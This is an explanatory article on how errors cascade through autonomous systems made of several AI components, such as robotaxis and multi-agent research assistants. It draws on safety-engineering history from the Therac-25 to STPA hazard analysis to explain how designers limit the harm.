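# Autonomous systems built from several AI components: how one part's failure reaches people, and how designers limit the harm

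## What these systems are and how one part's failure reaches a person

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include robotaxis, delivery and warehouse robots, and software agents that research a question or process a company's invoices. Very few consist of a single AI model. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the typical autonomous machine as a combination of sensors, decision and control logic, communications, and actuators (the motors and brakes that control movement). AI models now do several of these jobs, each working from another's output. An early mistake can therefore pass through several models before it shows up, for example as a car braking for no reason or a wrong figure in a report.

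### A vocabulary for failure

A restaurant can illustrate the terms engineers use for this. A guest tells the waiter about a peanut allergy. The waiter enters the order into a terminal, which prints a ticket in the kitchen. A cook works from the ticket, and a runner checks the plate against it before carrying the food out. The waiter, terminal, cook and runner are each a *component*, a part of the system with its own job. They form a *chain* because each works on the output of the one before.

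Suppose the terminal cuts off notes after twenty characters. That defect is a *fault*, and it can have no effect for months because most notes are short. One evening the word "peanut" falls past the cutoff and the ticket prints without it. The terminal has not done its job, which is a *failure*. The cook follows the ticket correctly and, seeing no warning, finishes the noodles in peanut oil. This is a *cascade*, in which one component's error causes or worsens errors in others. While the plate is on its way to the table, the restaurant is in a *hazard*, a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Harm is not certain, since the guest may smell the peanuts and leave the food alone.

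The manager had added the runner as a backup, but the runner reads the same ticket as the cook and misses the allergy for the same reason. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail at once for one shared reason, so backups don't help. Having three more people check the plate against the ticket would add nothing, but one person could catch the mistake by asking the guest.

The word "fault" fits learned components a little awkwardly. A programmer can find the line of code that cuts off the note, but an image model that misses one bus in a thousand may have no identifiable defect. The textbook chapter *Safety* notes that machine-learned models have no meaningful specification to check them against, and advises engineers to treat every such model as unreliable and design the rest of the system accordingly.

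### A robotaxi, part by part

Sensing comes first. Cameras supply colour and text, as on traffic lights and street signs. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Radar supplies speeds and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes this division of labour in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) and also treats its detailed road maps as another input.

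Perception turns these measurements into a list of objects, such as a cyclist or a parked van, with their positions and speeds, and identifies the drivable road between them. Prediction takes the list and forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses the list and the forecasts to produce a trajectory for the car, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this sequence. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives a standard example of a cascade through it, in which perception misreads a traffic light, planning produces a wrong path as a result, and the car may hit something. Kapse also notes that information is lost even when every part works, because a detector typically passes on only a box and a label ("car") and leaves out whatever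 else the image showed about the scene.

These names refer to jobs, which no longer always match separate programs. Waymo once had separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, but has since merged such pieces into fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a readable list of objects along with embeddings, which are long rows of numbers that only another neural network can use. A slower model, built to interpret images and language together, handles unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside an otherwise clear lane, that model can supply a signal to take another route. A decoder uses the output of both models to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

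A separate validation layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer independent, but according to the company's description, the decoder also produces signals for the validation, so the layer may share some of the main system's blind spots. How many it shares depends on what other inputs it uses.

The remaining component is a person who provides *remote assistance*, which means answering a vehicle's questions or giving it guidance from a distance without driving it continuously. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car reaching a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The software sends a worker a question about which lane the cones close. The worker can watch and rewind the camera feeds and view a 3D rendering of what the car has detected. The worker may identify the closed lane or, in the hardest cases, propose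 a path. The driving software treats the answer as one more input and can reject it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 such workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and none of them was continuously watching a car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven companies in 2026, concluded that self-driving firms still rely on remote workers in difficult situations.

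### A team of language-model agents

A language model can only produce text. To do anything else it needs *tools*, and Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, explains the mechanism. The model writes out a request with the right parameters, say a web search or a database query. Ordinary software around the model holds the passwords, carries out the request and usually feeds the result back in. An *agent*, in the sense used here, is a language model that pursues a task over many steps in this way. (Usage varies. Weber applies the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response.)

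When several agents work together, the most common arrangement puts one in charge, and Weber reports that such centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025. The agent or program in charge is the *orchestrator*, which splits a task among other agents, the workers, and assembles their results. One well-documented example is Claude's research feature, which its maker, Anthropic, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent receives the user's question, draws up a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off the lead agent's working text once it grows too long. The lead agent then writes instructions for each worker that set out an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the job. Workers search, assess what they find and return a condensed version. The lead agent combines the findings and may start more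 workers. Finally, a citation agent matches the statements in the report to their sources, and the report goes to the user.

In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which left out what the workers needed. One worker explored the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025, although no worker had broken down.

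Two more parts are common. Shared memory is a store that all the agents can read and write, so one agent's findings, right or wrong, can reach the rest without passing through the orchestrator. A checker, or verifier, receives a draft and either accepts it or returns it with objections. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve it. A checker also works better when it can't see the author's reasoning, so the grader in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* evaluates the output against written criteria in a separate context.

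But separate contexts make it harder for workers to share what they find. If a worker checking security finds a flaw that matters to a worker reviewing the design, it has to report the flaw to the orchestrator, which then tells the other worker. Anthropic reports that critical details often disappear after several such hand-offs. These prose reports lose information in much the same way as the detector's box and label.

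### Five good parts in a row

Suppose a chain has five components, each of them right 95% of the time, and the result is right only if all five are. The chance of that is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

So 23% of runs go wrong, although no single part is wrong more than one time in twenty. With ten such parts, 40% of runs go wrong, and with twenty, 64% do. For a team of agents, nobody can calculate this rate in advance, because the orchestrator sets the number of steps during the run.

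The multiplication is correct, but I would not want anyone to read 77% as a forecast.

 It assumes that the parts err independently of one another and that every error spoils the result. Real components break both assumptions.

If five parts in a chain are each right 95% of the time and all fail on the same occasions, such as in thick fog, the chain is right 95% of the time. If their errors never coincide, it is right only 75% of the time. Shared errors therefore make a chain fail less often, but they make a backup less useful. Two detectors that each miss 5% of pedestrians will both miss the same one in 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% of cases, twenty times as often, if they have the same blind spots. The National Academies describe a similar problem in how a car recognises that it has left its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions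 in which it is designed to work. If the check for fog relies on learned vision, it will also make errors, quite possibly in the conditions that degrade the rest of the car's vision. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents built on similar models also tend to fail on the same inputs.

Later parts can also absorb an error. *The missing link* (2021) points out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close but harmless when it is far away. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) defines a perception error as relevant to safety if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision. In systems with several agents, the agents can vote on an answer and outvote one that is wrong.

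Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how much a driving controller's decisions depend on what its object detector finds. They ran a detector on recorded street scenes at low and high resolution, and fed both results to a simple controller that chose between keeping speed, slowing down and braking hard. In one set of 3,376 frames, the better detection changed the controller's score in only 273, or 8%. In many of the other frames the two runs may have found the same objects, so an unchanged score does not necessarily mean the controller tolerated an error. Across the datasets and driving systems they tested, between 34% and 62% of the score changes were for the worse. In one frame, the high-resolution run detected a bus that the low-resolution run had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software's estimate of its position put it inside,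 and the controller braked hard. Missing the bus had hidden this position error in the low-resolution run. Cong and Luong scored single decisions offline, so they could not tell whether a moving car would have recovered a moment later.

This makes it risky to use the calculation to decide what to improve. Raising one of the five parts from 95% to 99% lifts the calculated figure for the chain from 77% to 81%, but it may not improve the real system at all. For example, the planners tested in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals* (2025) generally made poor use of predictions about other road users, however accurate the predictions were.

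Finally, a later part can enlarge an error. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that summarises market trends flawlessly but cannot reliably read the graphs in a financial report. The next agent typically accepts the misread figure as a premise, and the one after that builds on the result. Researchers have been measuring this spread between agents since 2023. Enlarging an error does not change the 77%, because the calculation already counted that run as a failure. It makes the failure worse, which a count of right and wrong runs does not measure.

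### Four routes to a person

A failure can reach three groups of people, who differ in how easily they can avoid or stop it. *Users* are the people the system is working for, such as a passenger or whoever typed the question. *Operators* run or supervise the system, such as a remote-assistance worker, the safety driver in a test car, or an employee who approves an agent's payments. *Bystanders* are everyone else the system can affect, such as a pedestrian or a job applicant whose file an agent has summarised. Users can decline to use the system and operators can often intervene, but bystanders haven't agreed to be involved and usually have no way to intervene.

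The most obvious way a failure can reach any of these people is through a wrong physical action. Braking hard for a bus that is not in the way can hurt the passenger or the driver behind. Failing to brake can kill someone, as it did in 2018 when an Uber test car struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

Wrong information causes harm when someone relies on it. The chapter *Safety* gives the example of medical software that suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician. The physician is the user, but the patient bears the harm. In a system of several agents, wrong information can also look well supported. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early research agents preferred web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. A citation agent might not catch this, because a claim copied from a poor source still matches that source.

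Harm can also come from a service that stops when somebody needs it. In early 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer had to get in and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A stopped car may endanger someone several streets away even when its own passenger is safe. When software stops, it can be harder to notice. Anthropic notes that in a team where a router passes messages between agents, a dropped message doesn't cause a crash, but the work never happens. If the message was a security alert, the company may not learn of the threat until after a break-in.

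The fourth route is a supervisor who is misinformed or warned too late. The National Academies observe that a human controller can lose track of the situation, miss the signs of a threat and then take the wrong action. The system's own errors make this more likely. If a car's perception has missed an object, the object will presumably be missing from the remote worker's 3D rendering as well, so the worker can see it only in the camera feeds. Requests for help also take time to arrive. Waymo gives a median one-way signal delay of 250 milliseconds to its workers abroad, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than three metres in that time, before anyone has read the request. In other systems, the supervisor may not be consulted at all. Weber reports that some office workflows call in a person only when a step is marked as critical or the system's confidence falls below a threshold. In those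 workflows, a wrong answer given with high confidence goes through unreviewed unless the step is marked as critical.

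## From the 1980s: reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system

Well before machine learning, safety engineers had good reasons to doubt that better parts or spare ones would be enough to prevent accidents. Many came from a nuclear accident in 1979, a series of radiation overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and an experiment with 27 student programmers.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with radiation. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died from the effects. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They had no detailed information on how AECL had developed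 the software, so they had to infer most of that history.

The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which it scanned across the area, and deeper tissue with X-rays produced from that beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. On the earlier Therac-20, circuits independent of the computer monitored the scanning, and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically block an unsafe operation) gave further protection. AECL decided not to duplicate all this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

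On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, which showed that the beam was ready. This took her under eight seconds, about the time the machine needed to set its magnets. The software checked for edits only early in that time, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays. Meanwhile, a separate routine read the corrected entry and positioned the turntable for electrons, and apparently no code checked that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

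The prescription was 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across. The machine stopped, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription, because the radiation had saturated the instruments that measured it. The operator was used to harmless pauses and pressed the key to proceed, which fired the beam again. She could not see or hear the patient, since the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised the sequence until he was fast enough to reproduce the fault.

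AECL repaired that fault, but a different one caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable only when a one-byte variable was not zero. The program added one to the variable on each pass, and since a byte cannot hold a number above 255, every 256th pass reset it to zero and skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes.

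The strongest evidence that the missing hardware mattered comes from the Therac-20, whose software contained the same fault that proved fatal on the machine in Tyler. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started typing unusual corrections. The protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt.

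AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company blamed a small switch, modified it, and told customers that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The Yakima hospital, which had its first overdose that December, later cited this claim as a reason it had not suspected the machine.

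The eventual repairs included a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. Leveson and Turner concluded that no design should give software sole responsibility for safety. They also warned against blaming only the software, because AECL had failed to follow up early reports. Yet thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reported in *The Therac-25* (2017) that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

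### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that adding a safety device, the obvious repair, can't always work. He later summarised the argument in an essay, *Accidents, Normal*. Perrow sorts systems by two properties. *Complex interactions* are those that designers and operators did not foresee, for instance because two subsystems share a part or because operators see conditions only through instruments. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another without slack, which leaves no time to pause or find a substitute before a failure spreads. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher.

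In 1979, four failures coincided at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

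Perrow called this a system accident, and "normal", meaning that it can't be ruled out in such a system, however rare it is. But he considered accidents caused by the failure of a single component far more common, and preventable. In his view, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the gas leak at Bhopal were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes.

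Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run dangerous operations for decades with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and credited the good records to training, close attention to small problems, and backup people and equipment. They also credited the practice of letting the people nearest a problem decide what to do, as on a carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

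Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both theories in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rates as less complex, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he may have inferred some systems' properties from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular.

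The other side studied only organisations with good records, so it couldn't show that their habits caused the success. Those organisations also had unusual advantages, including stable technology that they understood almost completely. Air traffic control isn't tightly coupled, because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart to give controllers time to correct a mistake.

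The sailor's authority works for a similar reason. Aborting a landing is nearly always safe at sea, where there is little other traffic. At busy airports, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops whenever it is in doubt protects people only where it is safe to stop.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, report an attempt to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organisations change over time. A good safety record makes people complacent, and their daily practice drifts away from the written procedure. The drift does little harm until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again. This explanation fits the cases on both sides, but perhaps too easily, because whenever a reliable organisation has an accident, its defenders can say it had already stopped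 being reliable.

I think Perrow's two properties are still useful despite the dispute, when treated as things engineers can change. A designer can add slack or separate two subsystems without adding another safety device.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The two camps disagreed most directly about redundancy, the use of backups. Common-cause failures can defeat it. One proposal for software was *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

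Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been run on several million.

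Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Given the published failure rates, at least two should have failed together on only about 127 tests if their failures had been independent.

Some pairs of programs failed together more often than the average suggests. In a million tests, one Virginia program failed 323 and one Irvine program failed 936. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed the same test. Instead, the Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. Other pairs never failed together, but nobody could have known which pairs without running the tests.

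About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Several students, for example, checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. If the points are on a line, the angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and the students forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

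The study covered only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Two programs that fail on the same test may give different wrong answers, which a comparison could still catch. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may deliver less reliability than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

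The method used to be expensive, but language models have now made extra versions cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again. The extra versions won't help much if the models that write them make the same errors.

### The redundancy sum

Suppose a braking system has two channels, either of which can stop the car, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

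0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures are shared. In 10,000 demands each channel fails ten times, and one of those failures disables both. The other nine can still coincide by chance, but this adds very little:

0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.000101.

The pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, but still only a tenth as often as a single channel. Halving the shared failures would nearly halve the pair's failure rate, while halving the other failures or adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

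The tenth is only an example, and the real share is hard to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has about an even chance of running as long again, if nothing else is known about it. Engineers would therefore need around 115,000 years to support the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours by testing alone.

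### The person left in charge

Many designers keep a human as the final backup. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automation weakens that backup. It is a short essay about industrial plants and flight decks that draws on studies of operators and of attention but reports no experiment of its own.

Designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. One of these tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. But skills decay without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because the process is behaving strangely.

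The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly starts without that feel for the process.

The other task left to the operator is monitoring the system. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging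 which of its decisions to accept.

Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The Therac-25 hid its failure in Tyler, when its screen showed an underdose although the patient had received an overdose.

Bainbridge recommends giving operators practice and time. Operators can control the process by hand for part of each shift or train on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. Operators of the best automated systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

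Waymo's remote workers don't have to keep watch, but they still join each scene partway through, without the understanding of what is happening that the operators Bainbridge described came in early to build.

People help systems work as well as contributing to their failures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would work without it. At Tyler, the operator's fast typing triggered the fault, but her memory of what she had typed helped to find it.

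### Accidents as a loss of control

Perrow's account and the redundancy calculation both begin with failures, but Leveson and colleagues object that some accidents involve none. They give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed even though its legs, software and engines all worked as specified. The legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded during descent, which the engineers knew about and considered normal. The software was specified to treat such a signal as touchdown, so it shut off the engines before the spacecraft had landed.

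More reliable parts would have made no difference. Leveson instead treats safety as a matter of control, in which an accident happens because nothing enforced a limit that the system had to stay within. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the theory for readers who work on AI. A controller, whether a person or a program, needs four things:

- a goal, which includes the safety limits it must enforce
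- some way to act on the process
- feedback about the state of the process
- a model of how the process works

Accidents often happen when a controller's model of the system no longer matches reality. The operator in Tyler had a goal and a working keyboard, but the machine gave her false feedback, so she believed the patient had received too little radiation and pressed "proceed".

This also changes what an investigator looks for. In 2016 a Tesla driver using the Autopilot feature died in Florida when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged. US investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers, but also found that the car could not identify the crossing lorry and that its design let a driver disengage for long periods. Based on these findings, Dobbe suggests that designers could restrict the vision system to situations where its errors can't be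 dangerous and prevent long periods of inattention.

### A hazard analysis at a crosswalk

Leveson's method for finding such limits before an accident is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). In an invented example, a robotaxi turns right from a main road into a side street, across a crosswalk.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury to a pedestrian or a passenger, and then the hazards that could lead to them. For example, the car might enter a part of the crosswalk that someone is using or about to use, or stop halfway through the turn with its rear still in the main road. The analysts don't list a pedestrian stepping out without looking, because the designers can't control that. Each hazard becomes a limit on the car's speed and position, which the designers can control.

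Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The planner controls the steering and brakes, and its feedback about the street is the list of objects from the perception component. A remote worker sees the camera feeds and can advise the planner. Above them, managers rely on incident reports to decide which streets the cars may use, and a regulator oversees the company.

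The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. Dobbe lists four kinds of control error, applied below to two of the planner's commands.

| Error | "Turn" | "Brake" |
|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | The car turns while someone is on the crosswalk | The car brakes hard for nothing with a bus close behind |
| Not given when needed | The car waits halfway through the turn although the crosswalk is clear | The car does not slow for someone stepping off the kerb |
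| Given at the wrong time | The car starts before a pedestrian has cleared its path | The car brakes too late to stop before the crosswalk |
| Applied too long or stopped too soon | The car keeps turning after a second person steps out | The car releases the brakes after a parent passes, although a child is following |

Finally, they work out how each entry could come about. The first is a turn while someone is on the crosswalk. The detector may miss the person, which is an ordinary failure. But the turn can also happen when every part meets its specification, as with the Mars lander. For example, the perception team may have set its software to report an object only after tracking it for 0.3 seconds, to suppress false alarms, while the planning team has assumed that any space without a reported object is free. If a child walks out from behind a parked van that hides part of the crosswalk,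 a car moving at five metres a second travels 1.5 metres before the software reports the child, and by then it may be too late to stop.

The remedy is to require perception to also report which parts of the crosswalk it can't see, and the planner to approach those parts slowly enough to stop. Neither team had this requirement, and a more accurate detector would not have met it. The analysts must then check the remedy for new hazards, because a car that creeps through the turn spends longer with its rear in the main road.

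The same steps apply to the software agents of 2025 and 2026. An agent that pays invoices has the command "pay", and it can pay a false invoice, miss a real one or pay too early. The control diagram would show that an orchestrator has weak feedback if it sees only its workers' condensed reports. Dobbe would extend the diagram to the institution that uses the system. Dutch authorities using a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud. Dobbe argues that a proper model would have included the harm a false accusation does to a family, and so would have required a way for families to contest accusations.

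Bloomfield and Rushby note that even the best methods of hazard analysis are imperfect and depend on the skill and experience of the people who use them. They add that mistakes are often most likely in the assumptions about a system's surroundings. For example, if nobody thinks of the parked van, no step of STPA will identify it.

The table also doesn't show how often any of its eight entries will happen. A company deciding whether its cars are ready for the public, or a regulator reviewing that decision, needs some estimate of the remaining risk, even though such estimates can be misleading, as AECL's 1 in 100 billion was.

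Safety requirements are harder to verify when a component is learned. Analysts can state that the planner must treat hidden space as possibly occupied, but if the planner is a neural network, they can't read its code to confirm that it does. Traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They prefer to place simpler, separately checked *guards* around the AI, much as AECL eventually did with its single-pulse circuit. That circuit only had to measure a beam, but a guard for the robotaxi has to locate pedestrians, which will usually require learned perception too.

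## From 2007: learned components joined in chains

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless cars competed in the Urban Challenge, a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They shared the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California, with human-driven traffic. About four and a half hours in, MIT's car, Talos, passed Cornell's car, Skynet, at a junction and turned in front of it just as Skynet moved off. They collided at little more than walking pace, and both finished the race.

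*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) uses the two teams' pooled logs to trace the crash through both cars' software. Engineers had written most of that software by hand, but the errors passed from part to part in ways that later appeared in chains of learned models.

### Two cars at a junction

Skynet reached the junction first. Its perception software assigned laser and radar readings to the wrong object, which produced a phantom obstacle in the lane. The software deleted the phantom after about two seconds, but the planner had already marked the lane as blocked and started a recovery routine, which backed the car up. Small errors in the laser readings then made the way ahead look blocked again, so Skynet waited. When the readings shifted slightly, it drove forward at about 1.5 metres a second. Talos was alongside by then, but Skynet's planner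 ignored it because Talos was outside the lane as the software had drawn it.

Talos's perception software sorted objects into static and moving ones, without identifying which were vehicles. It classed an object as moving only above 3 metres a second, because a wall can seem to move as a passing car's view of it changes. Skynet was moving at half that speed, so the software classed it as static. Talos's planner avoided the space in front of moving objects but not static ones, so it chose a path close around Skynet and then turned right to line up with its lane. When Skynet closed the gap, the planner had about half a second left. Its emergency plan was to brake while still steering along the last path, which crossed in front of Skynet.

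An ordinary bug in Talos's map drawing also contributed by making the lane three metres too wide. Without it, Talos would have queued behind the vehicle following Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues regard most of the other causes as hard trade-offs. With a lower speed threshold, for example, Talos would have treated Skynet as moving, but it would also have mistaken more walls for traffic.

Talos had earlier tried to recognise vehicles. In a test before the race, sensor noise made the software briefly lose a waiting car and then record it as a new arrival, so Talos drove out of turn. The team responded by removing vehicle labels, so that later parts could no longer depend on a wrong one. This worked well for most of the race, but the planner could not distinguish a car that had paused from a signpost. About ninety minutes before it hit Skynet, Talos had collided with another slow-moving competitor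 that it also treated as static.

### Three problems that Google's engineers named

Replacing hand-written rules with learned models makes it harder to know what one part of a system assumes about another. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described the problems this causes in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, which draws on experience with live systems at Google rather than on an experiment. Three of these problems concern chains of components. The examples below are invented.

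They call the first "changing anything changes everything". A learned model weighs all its inputs together, so a change to one input can change how it uses the others. Suppose a delivery robot uses a camera and a radar to decide when to cross a road. Engineers fit a better camera and retrain the model, which now relies more on the camera and less on the radar. The robot becomes worse at crossing in fog, although nobody changed the radar.

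Another problem is the *correction cascade*, a stack of models in which each model adjusts the output of the one below it. Suppose a company has a model that predicts how long pedestrians take to cross a street. In a town with many elderly residents, its predictions are two seconds too short, so a local team trains a small model to add the difference. Another team then adds a third model for snowy days. If someone later repairs the original model, the two corrections still apply, so the predictions become too long. Sculley and colleagues warn of an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

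The third is the *undeclared consumer*, a program that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. For example, an object detector might write its confidence scores to a log, where a maintenance team uses low scores to decide which cameras need cleaning. If a new detector is more accurate but gives lower scores, the team could send half the fleet for cleaning. The consequences would be more serious if the undeclared consumer were a program that sets the cars' speed. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access, so that nobody can use an output without registering first.

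### Finding the part to repair

When a chain gives a bad result, it can be hard to find the part that failed. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) showed why in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, using a system that writes captions for images. Such captions can describe pictures to people with impaired vision.

The system had three learned components. A detector listed words that seemed to fit the image, a language model wrote 500 possible captions from the list without access to the image, and a ranker picked the best match. In one case, all three contributed to a caption that mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector suggested "blender" with a low score, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the ranker chose that sentence despite the low score.

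Nushi and colleagues therefore tested repairs instead of assigning blame. For 1,000 images, they paid online workers to correct one component's output by hand, fed the corrected output back into the system, reran the remaining components, and asked other workers to judge the new captions.

| Part corrected by people | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
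| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. When workers fixed only the activities in the detector's word lists, such as "holding" or "playing", the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference of seven images could be chance, but one would expect better information to produce a clear gain. The language model often couldn't turn the corrected words into a sensible sentence, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

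Correcting the detector's list sometimes made the caption worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it generated a caption about a person instead.

The full set of repairs cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with rebuilding a component and finding that it doesn't help. But the workers' corrections were close to perfect, and a real repair may be much less accurate. The method also requires outputs that people can read, so it wouldn't work on the embeddings that now pass between Waymo's models, which nobody could correct by hand.

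### A planner tuned to an old mistake

Sculley and colleagues explain why a repair can do damage. If a model's input has always been slightly wrong, the model has probably adapted to the error, so correcting the input can make its output worse. People who tune a system by hand can also fit it to such an error, with the same result when the error is corrected.

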